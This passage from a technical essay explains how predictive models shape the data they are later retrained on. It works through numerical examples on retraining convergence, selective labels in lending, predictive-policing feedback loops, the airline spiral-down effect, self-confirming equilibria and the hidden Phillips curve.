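Subtracting one equation from the other shows that each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by b/(1 + d). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point exactly when b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. The oscillating risk score had a coefficient below −1 and no penalty. The calculation applies to each type of case separately, so the platform can show some videos far more often than others without affecting the result, as long as every video still appears in the data.

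Suppose a first model ranks two clips the wrong way round, predicting 0.8 and 0.6 when their signals are 0.6 and 0.8. With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and d = 0, the fixed point is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 times the signal, so predictions approach the signal itself even though feedback has nine times the signal's weight. The next predictions are 0.78 and 0.62. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so less than 10 percent of the initial error is left after 22 rounds. That would take about three weeks on a platform that retrains every night, but 22 years in a health service that retrains once a year.

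If b is 1.2, predictions for the first clip run 0.8, 1.02, 1.28 and keep growing without limit. A fixed point exists at −0.5 times the signal, but each retraining moves the predictions further from it. A penalty of d = 0.5 lowers the feedback factor from 1.2 to 0.8, and predictions settle at one third of the signal, which is 0.2 for the first clip and 0.27 for the second. The true outcomes are then 0.3 and 0.4, so the platform can trust the ranking but not the predicted values. Engineers normally use such penalties to prevent overfitting, but here the penalty weakens the feedback.

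Hardt's other remedy is *normalization*. After every fit, engineers divide all the predictions by their overall size, such as the square root of the sum of their squares. With b = 1.2, the second pair of predictions, 1.02 and 0.80, becomes 0.79 and 0.62. Dividing both by the same number keeps the ratio between the clips unchanged, so an arrow representing the pair keeps its direction. Without normalization, the old predictions grow every round while the signal keeps adding the same 0.06 and 0.08, so the signal makes up less and less of the total. Normalization holds the old predictions at a constant size, so adding the signal slowly turns the arrow towards the signal's direction. Hardt proves that, for any positive b, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the arrow and the signal by at most b/(a + b), unless the arrow starts in exactly the opposite direction.

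| Feedback coefficient and remedy | Where the two predictions settle | When the ranking becomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.9, no remedy | 0.6 and 0.8 | After 7 rounds |
| b = 1.2, no remedy | They grow without limit | Never |
| b = 1.2, penalty of 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.27 | After 7 rounds |
| b = 1.2, normalization | 0.6 and 0.8 | After 9 rounds |

### Whether retraining finds true quality

Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90 percent on display ranking and 10 percent on the item's quality, repeated optimisation will eventually settle on quality. This holds in the worked example because both clips have the same feedback coefficient. In practice the coefficients could easily differ. People who search for a clip by name will watch it wherever it appears, while views of a clip that people only come across by chance depend heavily on its placement.

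Hardt's paper also covers this case. If s is the signal's contribution to the outcome (a times the signal) and there is no penalty, each item settles at s/(1 − b), where b is that item's own feedback. For example, a better clip with a contribution of 0.5 and feedback of 0.2 settles at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, while a worse clip with a contribution of 0.4 and feedback of 0.6 settles at 0.4/0.4 = 1.0. The worse clip therefore ranks higher, even though retraining has converged and every prediction matches the outcome.

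With normalization, this pair still settles in the wrong order, at about 0.57 and 0.82. Hardt's more general theorem on normalization covers feedback that varies, but only in ways that leave the direction of the signal unchanged. A heavy penalty helps because the fixed point s/(1 + d − b) depends less on b as d grows, and the order becomes correct once d exceeds 1.2. However, engineers would need to know the feedback coefficients to tell how large a penalty is enough, and such a penalty pushes predictions far below the real outcomes.

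The stable signal is, by definition, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the deployed model. It includes the effect of quality, but also the clicks that a misleading title attracts in any position or, in lending, the effect of an employer's prejudice on a borrower's income. Even if retraining recovers the signal perfectly, someone still has to decide whether the organisation wants to reward it.

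Hardt shows that the same recursion can arise when the chance of a click responds to predictions along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, if the model predicts log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a click and the chance of no click) and engineers fit it with the matching loss. A response that jumps suddenly at a cut-off does not fit this scheme.

### Estimating feedback from successive models

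Engineers who know the feedback coefficient can calculate where retraining will converge without waiting for it. Hardt shows that they can work out the coefficient from three successive models, because each change in a prediction is b/(1 + d) times the change before it. In the first example, predictions for one clip run 0.8, 0.78 and 0.762. The changes are −0.02 and −0.018, and their ratio is 0.9, which is b in this example. The signal's contribution is then 0.78 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.06, and dividing by 1 − b gives the fixed point of 0.6. This method needs two rounds of retraining, while waiting for convergence would take 22 or more.

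This *two-step decoding* also works while predictions are growing without limit, and it works for each item separately. For the clips with unequal feedback, it would recover the contributions of 0.5 and 0.4, so the platform could rank the clips correctly. Engineers should rank by those contributions rather than by the stable point, because when b is 1.2, the stable point is −0.5 times the signal, which puts the best clip last.

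The method is fragile when data are limited. If the third prediction in the example is off by 0.002, at 0.764 instead of 0.762, the ratio falls to 0.8 and the estimated fixed point rises by 0.1 to 0.7. Using later rounds would make this worse, because the changes between rounds shrink as retraining converges, while sampling error does not. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows that the uncertainty in each retrained model also depends on the uncertainty in all earlier rounds.

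Drift causes a deeper problem, which more data cannot solve. If the signal's contribution changes over time, then with no penalty and a constant b,

latest change = b × previous change + change in the signal's contribution

The predictions 0.8, 0.78 and 0.762 fit a platform with feedback of 0.9 and unchanging tastes. They fit equally well if the platform has no influence and viewers are slowly losing interest, with average outcomes of 0.78 and then 0.762. Feedback of 0.5 also fits if the contribution of viewers' tastes falls from 0.38 to 0.372. Each additional round adds one equation but also one unknown contribution, so a longer sequence doesn't show which explanation is right. To separate its own effect from the trend, the platform needs evidence from outside the sequence of models, such as showings where it ignored the predictions.

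Even when tastes drift, repeated retraining gradually removes the influence of the first model. Suppose two platforms have the same audience tastes and feedback of 0.9 but different first models. Any change in tastes affects both equally, so the gap between their models still shrinks by a tenth each round. Both will follow the trend, and neither platform can tell from its models how much of the movement it caused.

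### Populations that remember earlier models

The data can also depend on earlier models. A loan applicant who opened a credit card to score better under last year's model still has it this year, and some applicants hear about a new model long after others. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map, whose only input is the current model, with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from the previous one and the new model.

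The condition for convergence is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the effect of both the previous data and the model. It is stricter than εβ/γ < 1 because a disturbance can persist in two ways, through the population's memory and through the model trained on the population's data. With squared error, ε must be below 1/2 instead of below 1.

Brown and colleagues show that the stricter condition is necessary with an example in which the next outcome is 1 + ε × last outcome + ε × prediction. Each retrained model predicts the last outcome, so each prediction is 1 + 2ε × the previous prediction. At ε = 0.6, predictions that start at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keep growing. Without the ε × last outcome term, they would settle at 2.5. Predictions still diverge at ε = 0.6 if the organisation waits for outcomes to settle before each retraining, because outcomes then settle at 2.5 + 1.5 × prediction.

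Memory can also stabilize a feedback loop. In another of their examples, a share δ of the population responds to the newest model each round while the rest stays as it was. With squared-error loss and a feedback coefficient of b, a short calculation shows that each retraining multiplies the error by 1 − δ + δb. If b is −1.25 and everyone responds at once, predictions swing more widely each round. If half respond each round, the factor is −0.125, and the swings almost vanish after two rounds. Self-reinforcing feedback with b = 0.8 converges more slowly when half respond, with a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.8.

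Brown and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who adjust their records to look creditworthy, using data on 18,357 people copied into three groups that reacted to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. Retraining every round reached the stable point sooner than waiting for all groups to catch up, but waiting needed fewer retrainings when responses were weak or moderate. The groups eventually received the same share of favourable predictions. Over the first ten rounds, however, when responses were moderate, the best-informed group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group, and waiting reduced this gap only to 2.09 percent.

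The authors acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that its population follows a fixed transition map, let alone measure ε. They therefore recommend reading their theorems as conditional: if the world is not too sensitive to the model or to its own past, simple retraining is a sensible strategy.

### Low regret and stability

Farina and Perdomo remove the conditions on how people respond, but they settle for a weaker kind of stability, which is a property of a collection of models instead of a single one.

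Their argument draws on online learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses a model, observes a new case and updates. The algorithm's *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, measured on the same cases. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if an opponent picks each case after seeing the model. This guarantee also covers a population that reacts to the model, because the opponent could pick any cases the population might produce.

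Suppose an organisation runs such an algorithm for T rounds, then picks one of the T resulting models at random for each new decision. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is performatively stable up to an error of regret/T, meaning that on the data the mixture produces, no single model would do better on average by more than that amount. The proof is short because low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the observed cases. Each case is a fair draw from the data that the current model produces, so differences between the sample and the true average cancel out in expectation.

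Retraining on all data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex, and the error shrinks roughly as (log T)/T. In the example where retraining on the latest data gave 0, 1, 0, 1, retraining on all the data gives 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. The predictions approach one half, which is also the optimal prediction.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem also holds when data depend on every earlier model, and when several organisations influence the same population. Earlier work on several organisations required the squares of their factors εβ/γ to sum to less than 1. Four navigation apps with a factor of 0.5 each would fail that condition, but the theorem covers them if each runs a no-regret algorithm.

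Farina and Perdomo see their result as explaining why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. Whether it does depends on what counts as runaway, because their theorem assumes bounded losses, which usually means predictions have a limit. Suppose a platform caps its predictions at 100 and retrains on the latest data with feedback of 1.2, as in the two-clip example. Both clips reach the cap within 26 rounds. Actual outcomes are then about 120, and 100 is the best prediction the cap allows, so the model is stable. The loop has stopped only because predictions hit the cap, and the platform can no longer use them to tell the clips apart.

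### Accuracy and welfare

Stability compares models on data that already exist, so it doesn't measure what would have happened to people under a different model. The clinic that pooled all its years of data was, in effect, running a no-regret algorithm, and its scores form a stable mixture. Yet twice as many patients with the marker went to hospital as would have if they had received care every year.

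Performative optimality takes into account the data that other forecasts would produce, but the only criterion is still prediction error. The school's two optimal forecasts have exactly the same performative risk, even though 10 percent of pupils graduate under one and 90 percent under the other. A school that wanted more graduates would have to include graduation in its objective and know how pupils respond to forecasts it has never made.

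Falling prediction error can even be a symptom of the feedback loop. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes systems whose users follow predictions closely and whose next training data include the results. In the paper's model, prediction errors that shrink to zero indicate a self-reinforcing loop. One example is a house-price model that learns from purchases it recommended. If buyers always paid the predicted price, Hardt's recursion would have a signal strength of 0 and a feedback coefficient of 1. Every price would then be a fixed point at which the model was perfectly accurate.

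## When the policy decides which outcomes are seen

In the cases so far, a policy changed people's outcomes, which the organisation then recorded. A policy can also affect only whether an outcome is recorded, which is called *selective observation*. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. An employer sees how well candidates work only after hiring them, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out. Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label, and they call such data *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail. A court finds out whether defendants turn up for trial or commit another crime only if a judge releases them.

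### The applicants a lender turns down

Suppose a lender makes money on a group of applicants only if more than 80 percent of them repay. A small early sample suggests that 70 percent of self-employed applicants would repay, although the true figure is 90. The lender refuses them all. No self-employed borrowers enter the data after that, so every retrained model still relies on the early sample and predicts 70 percent.

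If the lender instead predicts that 90 percent of seasonal workers will repay when only 70 percent will, it lends to them, sees three in ten default, and corrects the prediction. A lender that starts with errors in both directions therefore ends up too pessimistic, because it corrects only the errors that led it to lend.

Write O = 1 when the lender observes the outcome Y. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), this happens whenever the applicant's score reaches a cut-off, so the lender's records give

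E[Y|X, O = 1]

If approval depends only on X, this equals the true repayment rate for the kinds of applicant the lender approves. It is undefined for the kinds the lender refuses, because even a complete record of refusals contains no repayments. The problem is different when the lender's decisions change the outcomes themselves. If a high interest rate pushes borrowers into default, the lender sees every default and can start to work out the effect of its rates if it has recorded them. A lender can face both problems at once, since a new model may change both how applicants behave and whose outcomes the lender sees.

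The records can also make applicants look more likely to repay than they are. Suppose loan officers interview self-employed applicants and approve the half who make a good impression. Of those approved, 95 percent repay, but only 65 percent of the rest would have. If nobody recorded the impressions, a model fitted to the approved half will predict a 95 percent repayment rate for all self-employed applicants. A lender that replaces the interviews with this model and approves them all will find that only 80 percent repay. Testing the model on past borrowers would not have exposed the error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites research in which testing credit-scoring models on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of the models' accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

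Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. If a lender approves one in ten applicants of some kind, each approved applicant can count ten times, but if it approves none, it has no outcomes to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. They propose adding cases on which experts consistently agree to the training data, labeled with the outcome that the experts' decision implies. This fills the gap if the experts are right, but if they have all been wrong about the self-employed, for example, the model will be trained on their error.

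How to obtain missing outcome data depends on why the data are missing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that occur only after acceptance. A burglary that no officer records still happened, and a survey of victims might reveal it. A refused applicant has neither repaid nor defaulted, so the lender has to lend to some applicants it would otherwise refuse, or look at what happened when other lenders did.

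### Patrols that follow their own records

Police forces that send patrols where they have recorded crime before are in a similar position, because officers mostly discover incidents where they are. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Making with Limited Feedback*, treat this and the prediction of reoffending as problems of "partial monitoring", in which a decision-maker sees only part of the information needed to judge its decisions. The same group built a simple model of the policing loop from an urn of coloured balls:

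1. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows whether the incident was in North or South, two neighbourhoods of one city.
2. Every morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The day's patrol goes to the neighbourhood of that colour.
3. If the patrol finds an incident, someone adds a ball of the same colour. Nobody patrols the other neighbourhood that day, so it gains no ball.

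The chance of a patrol in North is therefore North's share of the records. Suppose first that the two neighbourhoods have equal crime and a patrol in either one finds an incident on one visit in ten. The shares eventually settle, but at a level that depends on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share for North between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. Skewed records don't correct themselves either. If North starts with three balls and South with one, North's final share averages 75 percent despite the equal crime.

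If the rates differ at all, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets practically all the patrols. Let n and s be the numbers of balls for North and South, and λ_N and λ_S the chances that a patrol finds an incident there. The expected gains per day are

North: λ_N · n/(n + s)  South: λ_S · s/(n + s)

North grows by λ_N/(n + s) and South by λ_S/(n + s), relative to what each neighbourhood already has. Like two savings accounts with different interest rates, they grow further apart, and the neighbourhood with the higher rate ends up with almost all of the total.

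How fast this happens depends heavily on how much the two rates differ. The following figures assume that the urn starts with 10 balls of each colour, and they ignore chance fluctuations. If patrols find incidents on 20 percent of visits in North and 10 percent in South, North has 90 percent of the records by the time the urn holds 900 balls, although it has only two thirds of the crime. With rates of 11 and 10 percent, reaching 90 percent would take more than 300 billion balls. When the difference is small, the runaway is still mathematically certain but would take too long to happen in practice, and the starting records and early luck matter far more. A force that always patrols the neighbourhood with the most records, instead of drawing at random, would almost immediately begin sending every patrol to the same neighbourhood.

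Residents also report incidents, and they do so wherever the patrol happens to be. Return to rates of 20 and 10 percent, and let residents add 0.2 reports a day in North and 0.1 in South. If p is North's share of the records, it settles where North's share of new records is also p:

p = (0.2 + 0.2p) / (0.4 + 0.1p)

The solution is about 0.73, which is still more than North's two thirds because discoveries follow patrols. South keeps some patrols because its residents keep calling. Reports help only to the extent that they reflect crime. If crime is equal but North's residents report it twice as readily, North's share of patrols drifts towards two thirds.

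The group's correction changes only the data that go into the predictor. When a patrol discovers an incident, the force adds it to the data with a probability equal to the *other* neighbourhood's share of the records. Suppose North has 90 percent of the records. In 1,000 days, patrols make 900 visits there and find 180 incidents, of which the force keeps a tenth, or 18. They make 100 visits to South and find 10 incidents, of which it keeps nine. The new records match the 2 to 1 ratio of crime, so the shares move back towards two thirds and one third. The force keeps all residents' reports because they didn't depend on the patrol. The filter resembles propensity weighting but is cruder.

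The filter has limits outside the urn model. Police must still patrol South occasionally, and they have to discard most of the incidents they discover in North. The filter also recovers only the rate at which a patrol records incidents, so if officers stop people more readily in North, the corrected data will still show more crime there.

### The Oakland simulation

PredPol, later called Geolitica, was one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software. It adapted its method from models of earthquakes. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula for the forecast crime rate in grid square n of a city:

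λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each record raises the forecast by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that this model suits earthquakes better than crime because "you have seismographs everywhere". Seismographs record an earthquake wherever it happens, but police usually record a drug sale only if they are looking for one.

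To find out how far police records depart from actual crime, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not rely on police data. They combined a synthetic population matching the city's demographics with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the rest of the city.

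They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

This part of the study had no feedback loop, although people often cite its figures as evidence of one. It used the real records regardless of what the algorithm flagged, so the result shows a model reproducing a skew that was already there. In a further run, Lum and Isaac added a loop by increasing the crimes observed in each targeted square by 20 percent and feeding the extra ones into later forecasts. The gap between forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares then grew well beyond the gap in the original data. This shows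 that the algorithm amplifies extra discoveries if officers make them. It doesn't show how many they make, because the 20 percent was an assumption.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where both authors worked, answered several objections to the study in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Some critics said that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. The group replied that the Oakland data did include reports that led to no arrest, and that the article had simplified its description. Others objected that people don't always use drugs at home. The group answered that about 65 percent of the incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors, so home addresses are a reasonable guide. In any case, the feedback run doesn't need accurate estimates of drug use.

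A harder objection is that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac had a good reason to choose drugs, because a health survey gave them something to compare with police records, but their choice leaves open whether burglary would behave the same way. Brantingham and colleagues point out that most such systems use crimes reported mainly by the public, such as burglary, robbery and assault. Any loop would then send patrols towards places where residents call the police. HRDAG answers that willingness to report also varies between neighbourhoods. That is a fair reason to distrust the data, but it would create a loop only if patrols changed people's willingness to report.

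### What happened in real deployments

The best field evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, had drawn the map, and the officers didn't know which. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

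Brantingham and colleagues later found that the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with and without the algorithm. Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in Foothill, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent.

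This is reassuring about a narrow question. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who also picked hotspots, so it would show no difference if both methods sent officers to the wrong places. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased, and arrest data don't include stops and searches. The design was also badly suited to finding a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within each division, so anything officers recorded on one kind of day could influence the maps for both.

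The trial suggests that burglary may produce a different kind of feedback. Reported crime fell by 7.4 percent at average patrol levels on algorithm days and by 3.5 percent on analyst days, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols prevent burglaries, victims in the flagged boxes report fewer of them, and the next forecast for those boxes falls. This change in the outcome counteracts the runaway feedback in the urn model.

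The neighbourhoods that gain patrols also vary by city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) modelled Baltimore with data from 2019 and 2020 and found feedback loops in both PredPol's method and simpler hotspot maps. Over 300 simulated days using all crime records, patrols concentrated mostly in white neighbourhoods, especially downtown. PredPol's method amplified bias faster than the hotspot maps but was fairer and more accurate on average.

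*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation of actual PredPol forecasts by the news outlet The Markup, which found that predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. The paper adds that there was no evidence that the extra police resources there were proportionate or achieved their purpose. Unequal forecasts could come from a feedback loop, from older bias in the records, or from real differences in reported crime. Telling these causes apart would require following a force's patrols, discoveries and forecasts over many rounds, which none of these studies did outside a simulation.

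### How an airline forgets its full-fare customers

Airlines hold back some seats for customers who will pay the full fare and sell the rest more cheaply. A standard method, the Littlewood rule, holds one more seat as long as the chance of selling it at the full fare is greater than the cheap fare divided by the full fare. With fares of 400 and 100, the airline holds a seat if that chance is above 25 percent. The airline estimates the chance from a forecast of full-fare demand, which it bases on past full-fare sales.

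*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses what happens when this method is used with customers who would pay the full fare but take a cheap ticket if they can get one. A customer who buys the cheap ticket leaves the same record as someone who could never have afforded more, so the airline no longer sees that they would have paid the full fare.

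*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a student thesis (Eijken, 2009), gives an example in which a plane has 60 seats and 50 customers want to fly, all of whom would pay 400 if they had to. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the airline forecasts full-fare demand from the latest flight alone. It starts with the best possible policy, which is to hold every seat for full-fare customers.

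| Flight | Seats held for the full fare | Cheap tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 17,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 14,000 | 30 |

After the first flight, the airline sees 50 full-fare sales, so it holds 50 seats at that fare and puts 10 cheap tickets on sale. Ten people who would have paid 400 buy them, so only 40 pay the full fare. The forecast falls to 40, and the airline releases another 10 seats. By the sixth flight everyone pays 100 and revenue is down to 5,000.

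Full-fare sales in this example equal the seats held minus 10, until they reach zero. In Hardt's recursion, this means a feedback coefficient of 1 and a constant contribution of −10. There is no fixed point, so the forecast drops by 10 per flight until it reaches zero.

Using a longer sales history slows the fall but does not stop it. In Eijken's own version, the airline uses the sales from every past flight. It holds 50 seats until flight 4, 40 until flight 16, 30 until flight 64 and 20 until flight 256. From flight 257 on, every customer flies at the cheap fare. Each stage ends at four times the flight number of the one before, because with these fares the airline follows the 75th percentile of its past sales, and that percentile drops only once three quarters of the history is at the lower level.

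Counting customers more carefully doesn't help either, since the example already assumes that the airline records everyone who wants a ticket, including those who arrive after a flight has sold out. Under the same assumption, the error goes upwards when demand exceeds capacity. With 70 customers for the 60 seats, an airline that first holds 40 seats would get 50 requests for full-fare tickets, then 60, then 70.

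An earlier conference paper on the model, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), has a less extreme mix of customers. A third want only cheap tickets, a third want only full-fare tickets, and a third will buy either but prefer the cheap ones. The fares are 1 and 0.7, and the plane has 100 seats. The best policy holds 95 seats for full-fare customers. A manager who wrongly assumes that nobody switches between fares, and never updates the forecast, would hold 70 and lose some revenue. If the manager instead keeps refining the forecast with sales data, the number of seats held falls over hundreds of flights to the worst possible level, which loses more revenue than never updating the forecast.

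Simulations by Boyd and colleagues had produced the same effect in 2001, and some people in the industry already knew of it. Eijken tested a version of the seat rule that allows for customers who switch to the full fare when cheap tickets run out. This version made the spiral milder but didn't remove it. He also warns that avoiding the spiral shouldn't be the only goal, because a method can prevent it and still earn little.

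### Beliefs that the data never contradict

Once everyone flies at the cheap fare, the airline forecasts zero full-fare demand, and its sales match that forecast on every flight. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines the term by two conditions: each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way. The beliefs can still be wrong about situations that never arise.

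For a single organisation, the definition comes down to two conditions:

- The policy is the best one available if the organisation's beliefs are true.
- The beliefs agree with everything the organisation observes under that policy.

The lender meets both conditions. If only 70 percent of self-employed applicants would repay, refusing them is right, and the lender sees no evidence that more would. The same can be true when a policy changes outcomes. The radiotherapy centre correctly predicted that 20 percent of its untreated patients with fast tumours would survive, but it was wrong about the effect of the treatment it no longer gave them.

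This also explains why more data of the same kind doesn't help. To choose between two hypotheses, we compare how probable each makes the data. The lender's hypotheses are that 90 percent of the self-employed would repay, or 70 percent. The lender refuses each new self-employed applicant, so the record shows a refusal and no outcome. Both hypotheses make that record equally probable, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and it is still 1 after a million such applicants. Meanwhile, the lender's estimates for salaried borrowers become extremely precise, which may make the whole model look more trustworthy than it is.

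The lender would learn far more from a few loans to self-employed applicants. If it made 20 and 18 were repaid, the data would favour a repayment rate of 90 percent over 70 percent by about ten to one. But a lender who believes the rate is 70 percent expects to lose money on those loans. Taking such an action to learn from its outcome is called *exploration*, and a lender whose policy is to maximise expected profit on the next loan has no reason to do it.

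Game theorists have looked for conditions under which false beliefs of this kind do no harm. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. Fudenberg and Levine gave conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of their theorems.

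The definition also doesn't cover players who use what they know of others' interests to predict their behaviour, because it only requires beliefs to agree with what players observe (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015). A lender could reason this way without any new data. If a competitor that wants to make money has lent to the self-employed for years, those borrowers probably repay, so the lender can suspect its own model before lending to any of them.

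## How economic policy hides the relationships it relies on

An airline that sells only cheap tickets loses sight of full-fare demand because it never records it. A central bank has decades of records on inflation, output and every interest-rate decision, but if it does its job well, those records may contain almost no trace of the relationship that its decisions depend on.

### The thermostat

Suppose that each unit of fuel makes a room 2 degrees warmer than the air outside, and a thermostat holds the room at 20 degrees. The heater burns 5 units on a day when it is 10 degrees outside, 10 units at 0 degrees and 15 units at −10. Because the room is always at 20 degrees, an analyst who compares fuel use with room temperature finds no relationship, concludes that heating does nothing, and recommends switching it off to save money.

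A thermostat that supplies only 90 percent of the fuel needed is even more misleading. The room is at 19, 18 and 17 degrees on those three days. It is coldest when fuel use is highest, so heating appears to cool the room.

The weather is a confounder here, but recording it doesn't solve the problem. Fuel use follows the outdoor temperature exactly, so the analyst never sees two days with the same weather and different amounts of fuel. To separate their effects, someone would have to adjust the dial on a few days for reasons unrelated to the weather. The flat indoor temperature record isn't evidence that the heating works either, because a cellar that stays at 20 degrees all year would produce the same record with its heater disconnected.

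Economists credit the analogy to Milton Friedman, but in 1963 Kareken and Solow had already raised the same objection to his own evidence on money and income. They pointed out that a policy that perfectly stabilised income would erase any visible link between income and money. *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (McLeay and Tenreyro, 2019) traces the idea to their critique. In 1972, Goldfeld and Blinder added that an authority that stabilises the economy well will appear to have little effect on it, while an incompetent one will appear powerful.

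### Deriving the hidden Phillips curve

The *Phillips curve* is the relationship between inflation and how busy the economy is. The economist A. W. Phillips fitted the original in 1958 to British wages and unemployment. Modern versions often use the *output gap*, the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. McLeay and Tenreyro assume that the curve always holds and ask what the data would look like under a competent central bank. Leaving out expectations, and measuring inflation as its distance from the bank's target, the curve is

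inflation = k · gap + u

Here k is the slope and u is a cost shock, such as a jump in oil prices. The bank dislikes both inflation and output gaps, so it chooses the gap that minimises inflation² + m · gap², where m is the weight it puts on output. Substituting the curve into this expression and setting the derivative to zero gives 2k(k · gap + u) + 2m · gap = 0. The bracket is inflation itself, so the bank's rule is

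inflation = −(m/k) · gap

When costs push inflation up, the bank holds output down, but only partly, because lost output also hurts. Solving the two equations together gives

gap = −k · u/(k² + m)  inflation = m · u/(k² + m)

With k = 0.5 and m = 0.25, the gap is −u and inflation is 0.5u:

| Cost shock | Output gap | Inflation, relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | +2 | −1 |

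The points lie exactly on a line with a slope of −0.5, although the true slope is +0.5. An analyst who trusted that line would advise the bank to raise the gap by 2 points to lower inflation by 1 point. If the bank did so, inflation would rise by 1 point.

The fitted slope, −m/k, is the slope of the bank's rule. If the true curve were twice as steep (k = 1), the fitted line would look flatter, with a slope of −0.25. If the bank cared only about inflation (m = 0), inflation would never leave its target, as with the perfect thermostat. The blog post *A hand on the thermostat* applies this to Canada, where the curve has looked much flatter since the central bank adopted an inflation target.

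Changes in demand would reveal the true slope, because a fall in spending lowers output and inflation together. But the bank has no reason to tolerate such a fall and offsets it completely, so only the cost shocks show up in the data.

Real central banks make mistakes, and these help the analyst. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, gives a formula that covers them. Write the bank's behaviour as gap = d − a · inflation, where a is k/m and d contains policy errors and the changes in demand that the bank fails to offset. If d and u are independent with variances D and U, the fitted slope is

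(k · D − a · U) / (D + a² · U)

In the example, a is 2. If the two variances are equal, the fitted slope is −0.3. If D is four times U, the slope is zero, and an economist might conclude that the curve no longer exists. If D is a hundred times U, the slope is 0.46, close to the true value.

How much this matters depends on how close actual policy is to optimal policy. McLeay and Tenreyro tested this in a large model that the Bank of England uses for forecasting. With an interest-rate rule estimated from actual behaviour, the simulated data still showed a positive slope. The slope turned negative only when they replaced that rule with optimal policy. The simulation therefore supports the claim that optimal policy can reverse the slope seen in the data, but not that actual policy has done so.

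### Recovering the curve

To estimate the Phillips curve, economists need changes in output that cost shocks didn't cause. The estimates below use unemployment instead of the output gap, so the curve's slope is negative if the relationship holds.

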